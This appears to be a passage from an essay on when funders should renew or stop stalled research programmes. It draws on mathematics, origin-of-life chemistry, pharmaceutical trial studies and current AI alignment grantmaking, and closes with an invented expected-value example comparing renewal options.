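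So years without reported progress in mathematics turned out to be weak evidence that a problem was out of reach. This doesn't show that alignment programmes also just need more effort, because these mathematical problems had two advantages that most alignment goals lack. Each had a precise statement, and other people could check a proposed answer.

Even in mathematics, the first of these takes work. When the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected Paul Erdős's problems, some were ambiguous, and he had to choose the most sensible version of each of those before anybody could solve it (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Some collections go further on the second. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems chosen so that a computer program can check any proposed solution, so an AI can make thousands of attempts without using up an expert's time.

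Parts of the alignment programmes do meet both conditions. ARC's conjecture about circuits is precise, and so are the theorems about debate. A proof checker might have caught the mistaken definition of stability in the earlier preprint, but it could not establish how often people's important questions have stable arguments. ARC's matching sampling principle cannot be proved yet, because nobody has defined "mechanistic".

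Agent foundations is further from being ready. In the 2026 forum thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, people discussed whether mathematicians who were losing their usual problems to AI could work on agent foundations instead. One participant doubted that anyone could simply point newcomers to the parts that matter. If human mathematicians would need years to see what the questions are, any list of precise conjectures given to an AI would be somebody's guess at those questions.

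Extra effort could even make Wentworth's problem worse. A researcher who can get a theorem proved in an afternoon may choose a version of the question that is easy to state, then publish ten more theorems like it. The number of results would rise steeply and become an even worse measure of progress.

Where a question is precise, failed attempts by AI will become worth recording, although one failure is weak evidence. If a conjecture has a 50% chance of being provable, and a single attempt has a 10% chance of proving it if it is, one failure lowers the chance that it is provable to only 47%. Twenty independent failures would lower it to about 11%, but attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent.

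AI may speed up chemists less than mathematicians, because QT45 takes 72 days to copy itself however quickly an AI designs the next experiment. But chemists can run many reactions at once, and they already know what a successful copy would look like. Alignment researchers working on the tampered camera problem still have to define precisely what it means for a network to do well for the wrong reasons.

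## Deciding whether to keep funding a programme

A funder deciding whether to renew a programme can make a mistake by ending a sound one or by continuing to pay for an unsound one.

### What each mistake costs

Funding an unsound programme wastes money and researchers' time, and in alignment the time may be the bigger loss. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If ten researchers spend three years on an unsound programme, other projects lose 30 potential researcher-years, which a funder can't easily replace by spending more.

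When a funder ends a sound programme, the field loses whatever the programme would have achieved that other people would not. Orgel published his pessimistic review of nucleotide chemistry in 2004, five years before Sutherland's group announced its route to the nucleotides C and U. A funder who had cut off that group because of the review would probably have delayed the discovery, perhaps by a long time.

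The length of the delay depends on what happens to the team. After it breaks up, its members take other jobs, and a new team has to relearn much of what they knew but never published, such as which reactions fail for trivial reasons. A shortage of skilled people therefore makes both mistakes worse, because continuing an unsound programme keeps them from other work, and a sound programme that was stopped can't easily get them back.

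A funder can stop a programme next year but can't quickly restart one, which makes continuing look safer. The same is true at every renewal, so a funder who always accepts this argument will never stop. Funding an unsound programme is also a more visible mistake than ending a sound one too soon, because the spending appears in the accounts every year, while nobody can point to the results the ended programme would have produced. A funder may therefore stop too early if it mainly fears embarrassment, or too late if it mainly listens to grantees.

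### Tolerance for early failure

The best-known evidence for patience comes from American medical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI, a private foundation, gives scientists long, flexible support and tolerates early failure, while NIH grants are shorter and require applicants to describe their projects in more detail. To allow for differences in ability, the study took account of each scientist's record before the HHMI appointment and looked at how it changed afterwards.

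The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones. We would expect this if they were taking more risks.

Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true". HHMI selects a small elite, and its selectors may have seen promise that earlier publications did not show. Nintil adds that Azoulay is unsure how well the model would work on a larger scale.

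The study is about basic research, so it applies to chemistry and alignment better than evidence from industry does. But HHMI was patient with scientists rather than with particular lines of work, so a scientist whose idea failed could drop it and keep the laboratory. The result is therefore a good reason to give researchers long grants, but a much weaker reason to renew a stalled programme because its members want to continue.

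### Drug companies that continue too long

In industry it is easier to see when people should have stopped. A new drug goes through a small Phase I trial, mainly to check its safety, then a larger Phase II trial to see whether it works, and then a very large Phase III trial. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with early-stage ones, which had not yet developed a successful drug and often had only one or two in trials.

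| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies | Early-stage companies with a lot of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that went from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs that went from Phase II to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that Phase II succeeds, X the value of success, I the cost of the trial and A what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. It should continue if

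pX − I ≥ A

But if the company stops, managers may lose their jobs, or expertise that is useful only for this drug. If continuing is worth an extra b to them, they will continue whenever pX − I + b ≥ A. If X is $100 million, I is $20 million and A is $5 million, the company should continue only when the chance of success is at least 25%. With a b of $10 million, the managers will continue whenever it is at least 15%. Guedj and Scharfstein note that b could also stand for over-optimism.

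Reluctance to stop can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying the rates in the table suggests that about 16 of every 100 drugs from mature companies reached Phase III, compared with about 8 from early-stage companies. If the early-stage companies had started with equally good drugs and only kept some weak ones too long, at least as many of their drugs should have reached Phase III. They probably started with worse drugs or ran their trials less well. Still, the companies that could most easily afford to continue did so most often and had the worst results, which fits the explanation about managers.

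Alignment organisations differ in the same way. DeepMind's interpretability team could deprioritise sparse autoencoders and move to other projects, while an organisation built around one programme may have to close if it abandons that programme. MIRI is a partial counterexample, since its leaders announced that their own 2017 research directions had largely failed. A funder can make it easier for a team to admit failure by promising in advance to support its next project if it ends the current one. HHMI does something close to this.

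Companies sometimes stop developing a drug for reasons unrelated to the drug itself. *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* reports that when the stock market fell in the months after a trial announcement, public companies became 40% less likely to take an early-stage drug to the next phase. A foundation whose investments have lost value could make the same mistake with a research programme. If it has to close the programme to save money, it should at least record that reason, so that nobody later takes the closure as evidence that the programme was failing.

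### Learning from a rival's failure

A funder can also learn from failures in projects it did not fund. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) used drugs in Phase II trials between 1997 and 2014 to study how companies responded when a competitor abandoned a drug. The competitor's exit means more customers for the remaining companies, but the failure may also reveal a problem with the science. Krieger compared projects before and after such news with similar projects that had received none.

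When the competitor's drug used the same technology against the same disease, companies became more than twice as likely to end their own project. The termination rate rose by 18% when only the technology was the same, and did not change on average when only the disease was the same. Krieger estimates that companies would have spent over $2 billion more on trials if they had not learned from competitors.

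Krieger measured what the companies did, not how the abandoned drugs would have turned out, so we can't tell whether the companies were right to stop or overreacted. But the pattern is sensible, because a failure is most informative about projects that depend on the same assumption.

Basic researchers rarely get such clear news. A drug trial has a definite end and companies announce many of the outcomes, while a chemist or alignment researcher may move on without publishing anything. Even when a failure becomes public, a funder may not consider it until the next grant renewal. In Krieger's model, a competitor's failure gives a company an extra opportunity to decide whether to continue its own project. A funder could do the same by reviewing related grants whenever an important negative result appears. DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders would have been a good occasion for such a review.

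### Finish lines for the origin of life

All these decisions are easier if people agree on what would count as success. Mathis and Smith (2025), in *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs*, want NASA, a major funder of research on the origin of life, to help the field set such goals. Origin-of-life researchers work in separate laboratories, so they never have to agree on priorities the way astronomers must before building a space telescope. Mathis and Smith propose a list of "Finish Lines", each describing a result that everyone could recognise as achieved or not. NASA would reward teams that reached one, while continuing to give ordinary grants.

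One of Mathis and Smith's five examples is evolving a self-replicating RNA system that uses DNA. If life began with RNA, it must have switched to DNA at some point, and nobody knows how. Chemists could try to evolve one ribozyme that copies RNA sequences into DNA and another that copies them back, or look for conditions in which natural selection favours storing information in DNA. Mathis and Smith think that if no gradual switch is possible, RNA chemistry is irrelevant to how life on Earth began.

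It would take many failures to show that the goal is out of reach. The ribozyme 24-3 can already copy short stretches of RNA into DNA, so part of the goal looks reachable. But the full goal also requires an RNA system that replicates, which nobody has, so a team could fall short for reasons unrelated to DNA.

In another example, chemists would test the role of chance by running an experiment like Miller's many times, from starting conditions as nearly identical as they can measure, and trying to get completely different mixtures of products. The mixtures could differ this much if tiny differences grew and then became locked in. If they did, the exact conditions on the early Earth would matter less than most chemists think, which would bear on their dispute about which conditions are plausible. If nobody can produce such different mixtures, Mathis and Smith would conclude that a planet's chemistry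 determines what its life is made of.

Success would be much more informative than failure here, too. A dozen flasks with the same contents would rule out one design and leave many others to try. Contamination could also look like success, so Mathis and Smith want specialists in preventing it to take part.

They leave out the largest goals, such as making an RNA that copies itself, because they think researchers are already pursuing these. They prefer intermediate goals that people can measure precisely with current methods. This makes sense for a funder, since a prize for self-copying RNA would have gone unpaid for decades without helping anyone decide which approach to support.

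But intermediate targets can narrow a field too soon. The 2015 workshop report *A Strategy for Origins of Life Research* warned against hastily rejecting approaches that seem indirect, because no discipline had solved the central problem. Mathis and Smith want to end some lines of research to make room for new ideas. They answer the concern about narrowing by saying that researchers themselves should propose and revise the goals, but researchers have favourites too. For example, one of the five finish lines uses the assembly index, a measure of molecular complexity, and Mathis co-wrote the 2021 paper that proposed it as a sign of life.

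A target can also become outdated. If a funder had offered a prize in 2001 for a ribozyme that could make an RNA strand longer than itself, the Cambridge laboratory would have won it in 2013, even though the folding problem was still unsolved.

The 2015 report proposed competitions too, including one for the best artificial cell, but it also proposed "safe harbors" where researchers on the edges of established fields could get long-term support. It recommended experiments lasting decades or centuries, which no ordinary prize would reward. Using both kinds of funding seems right, because a prize pays only for success and a small team needs other money to make the attempt.

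### How alignment funders decide

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts the next largest, Longview Philanthropy, at an expected $350 million. If a funder as large as Coefficient Giving stops supporting a programme, the programme may end.

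Coefficient Giving has also become faster at approving grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. It says it is moving faster mainly because AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and because it expects a wave of new donors, whose money organisations can use well only if they have already had time to grow.

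Renewals have also become larger. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside Coefficient Giving, describes a special focus on expanding the best performers. Epoch AI received $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four years. Coefficient Giving explains how it increases funding and says that it turns down many good proposals, but it doesn't explain what would make it end a programme. Its grantmakers have little time, but they could quickly ask applicants when to expect a result and what would count as failure.

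Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, its funder's largest AI safety grant. Irving co-wrote the original proposal for debate. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring targets and computing needs. These conditions stop the funder from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use. They don't test whether its theoretical work is succeeding, so a failing programme that hired quickly could still meet its targets.

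The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spreads its money more widely. Its Alignment Project awarded about £27 million to 60 projects in its first round, an average of £450,000 each, with a limit of £1 million per project. Applicants first send a short expression of interest. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, those who pass spend four weeks improving the full application with a research sponsor. That would be a good time to agree on an informative test.

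Sixty small grants make it less likely that one wrong assumption will ruin all the work, provided the projects don't all share it. Judging the renewals may be harder than making the first awards. Resolution grew partly out of the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project, so some of the people who know most about the first round now work for a grant recipient.

### ARIA's change of course

The clearest case of a funder stopping is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help persuade governments to allow powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

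Part of the programme was to develop specialised AI systems for this work. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals. It then offered a single £18 million grant in its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025), with applications due on 1 October.

Shortly before that date, ARIA cancelled the competition. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably not choose any of the applicants. It had not occurred to him that he could cancel so late until a colleague suggested stopping immediately.

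ARIA concluded that the planned research was no longer worth £18 million because someone else would probably do it. It did not conclude that the research would fail, but expecting others to do the work is a good reason to stop even a sound programme. Stopping at this point also caused little disruption, since the winner had not yet hired anyone, though the five teams lost much of the benefit of their work.

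Ammann, who took over the programme, writes in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million went to open-source tools for mathematical checking. Ammann adds that the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

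These changes need separate judgements. Moving money to a better way of reaching the same goal is ordinary good management. Replacing the goal may also be wise, but anyone who reviews the programme in 2027 should remember that it could meet its new aims without having made progress towards gatekeepers.

### A renewal with numbers

Suppose a funder thinks a stalled alignment programme has a 25% chance of being sound. All the figures here are invented. A full team costs $4 million a year. If the programme is sound, the remaining work is equally likely to take any length of time up to ten years, so each year of full work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The funder would pay $300 million for a decisive result before the deadline and nothing for one after it.

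With a full renewal, the team works until it succeeds, reaches the deadline or has used up the ten years. The funder could instead pay $2 million for one informative test, which takes the team's key people a year and stops the main work during that time. A sound programme passes 80% of the time and an unsound one 5%. The funder pays for full work only after a pass.

A third choice is a small grant of $500,000 a year, which keeps the key people together for two years. They make no progress in that time, but another laboratory is running an equally good test and will report when the two years end. Finally, the funder could let the team disperse and wait for that laboratory's result. If the result is good, rebuilding the team takes four more years.

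If the deadline is eight years away, full renewal has a 25% × 80% = 20% chance of success, which is worth $60 million. The average cost is about $29 million, mostly because an unsound programme would run for all eight years. The expected net value is therefore about $31 million.

If the funder tests first, only seven years remain. The chance that the programme is sound, passes and succeeds in time is 25% × 80% × 70%, or 14%, which is worth $42 million. But the average cost falls to less than $7 million, including the test, because nearly all unsound programmes stop after a year. That leaves $35 million, so testing first is better even though it makes success less likely.

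| Choice | Deadline in 3 years | Deadline in 8 years | Deadline in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full renewal | **$11 million** | $31 million | $40 million |
| Test first | $8 million | **$35 million** | $52.5 million |
| Small grant while waiting for news | $4 million | $31 million | **$53.5 million** |
| Let the team disperse and rebuild it after good news | $0 | $10 million | $49 million |

A funder with three years left doesn't have time for a one-year test. If there are fifteen years left, even a two-year wait leaves enough time for all the work, so the funder may as well get the information in the cheapest way. The difference between the small grant and the test is then only $1 million, so a funder who doubts that the other laboratory will report on time should pay for the test.

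The last row shows the effect of losing the team. With eight years until the deadline, spending $1 million to keep the team together raises the expected value by about $20 million. With sixteen or more years, letting it disperse has a slightly higher expected value than the small grant, but only because the example gives no extra value to an earlier result.

A small grant can also create a team. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how $143,000 in 2023 started Timaeus, an alignment group that later became part of Resolution. Manifund chose this case because it went well, and a large later grant reflects another funder's opinion rather than a research result. Even so, a funder could make many unsuccessful grants of that size for what the full team in the example costs in one year.

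The test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Full funding makes sense here if the programme has more than about a 13% chance of being sound. Failing a harder test, which a sound programme fails 80% of the time and an unsound one 95% of the time, would lower that chance only from 25% to 22%. The funder would renew whether the programme passed or failed, so it could save the $2 million by skipping the test.

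A good test can also give supporters and critics something to agree on. A critic who thinks the programme has only a 10% chance of being sound would expect a full renewal with an eight-year deadline to lose about $7 million. But they would expect the test to be worth about $12 million, because it could show at low cost that the programme is sound.

Nobody knows the real deadline for alignment. If the funder thinks deadlines of 3, 8 and 15 years are equally likely, testing first is worth $32 million on average, the small grant $29 million and full renewal $27 million. The funder could do slightly better by paying a second team $2 million to run the test while the first continues its work, and ending the programme if the test fails. That would be worth about $34 million on average, if the funder can find a second team with the right skills.
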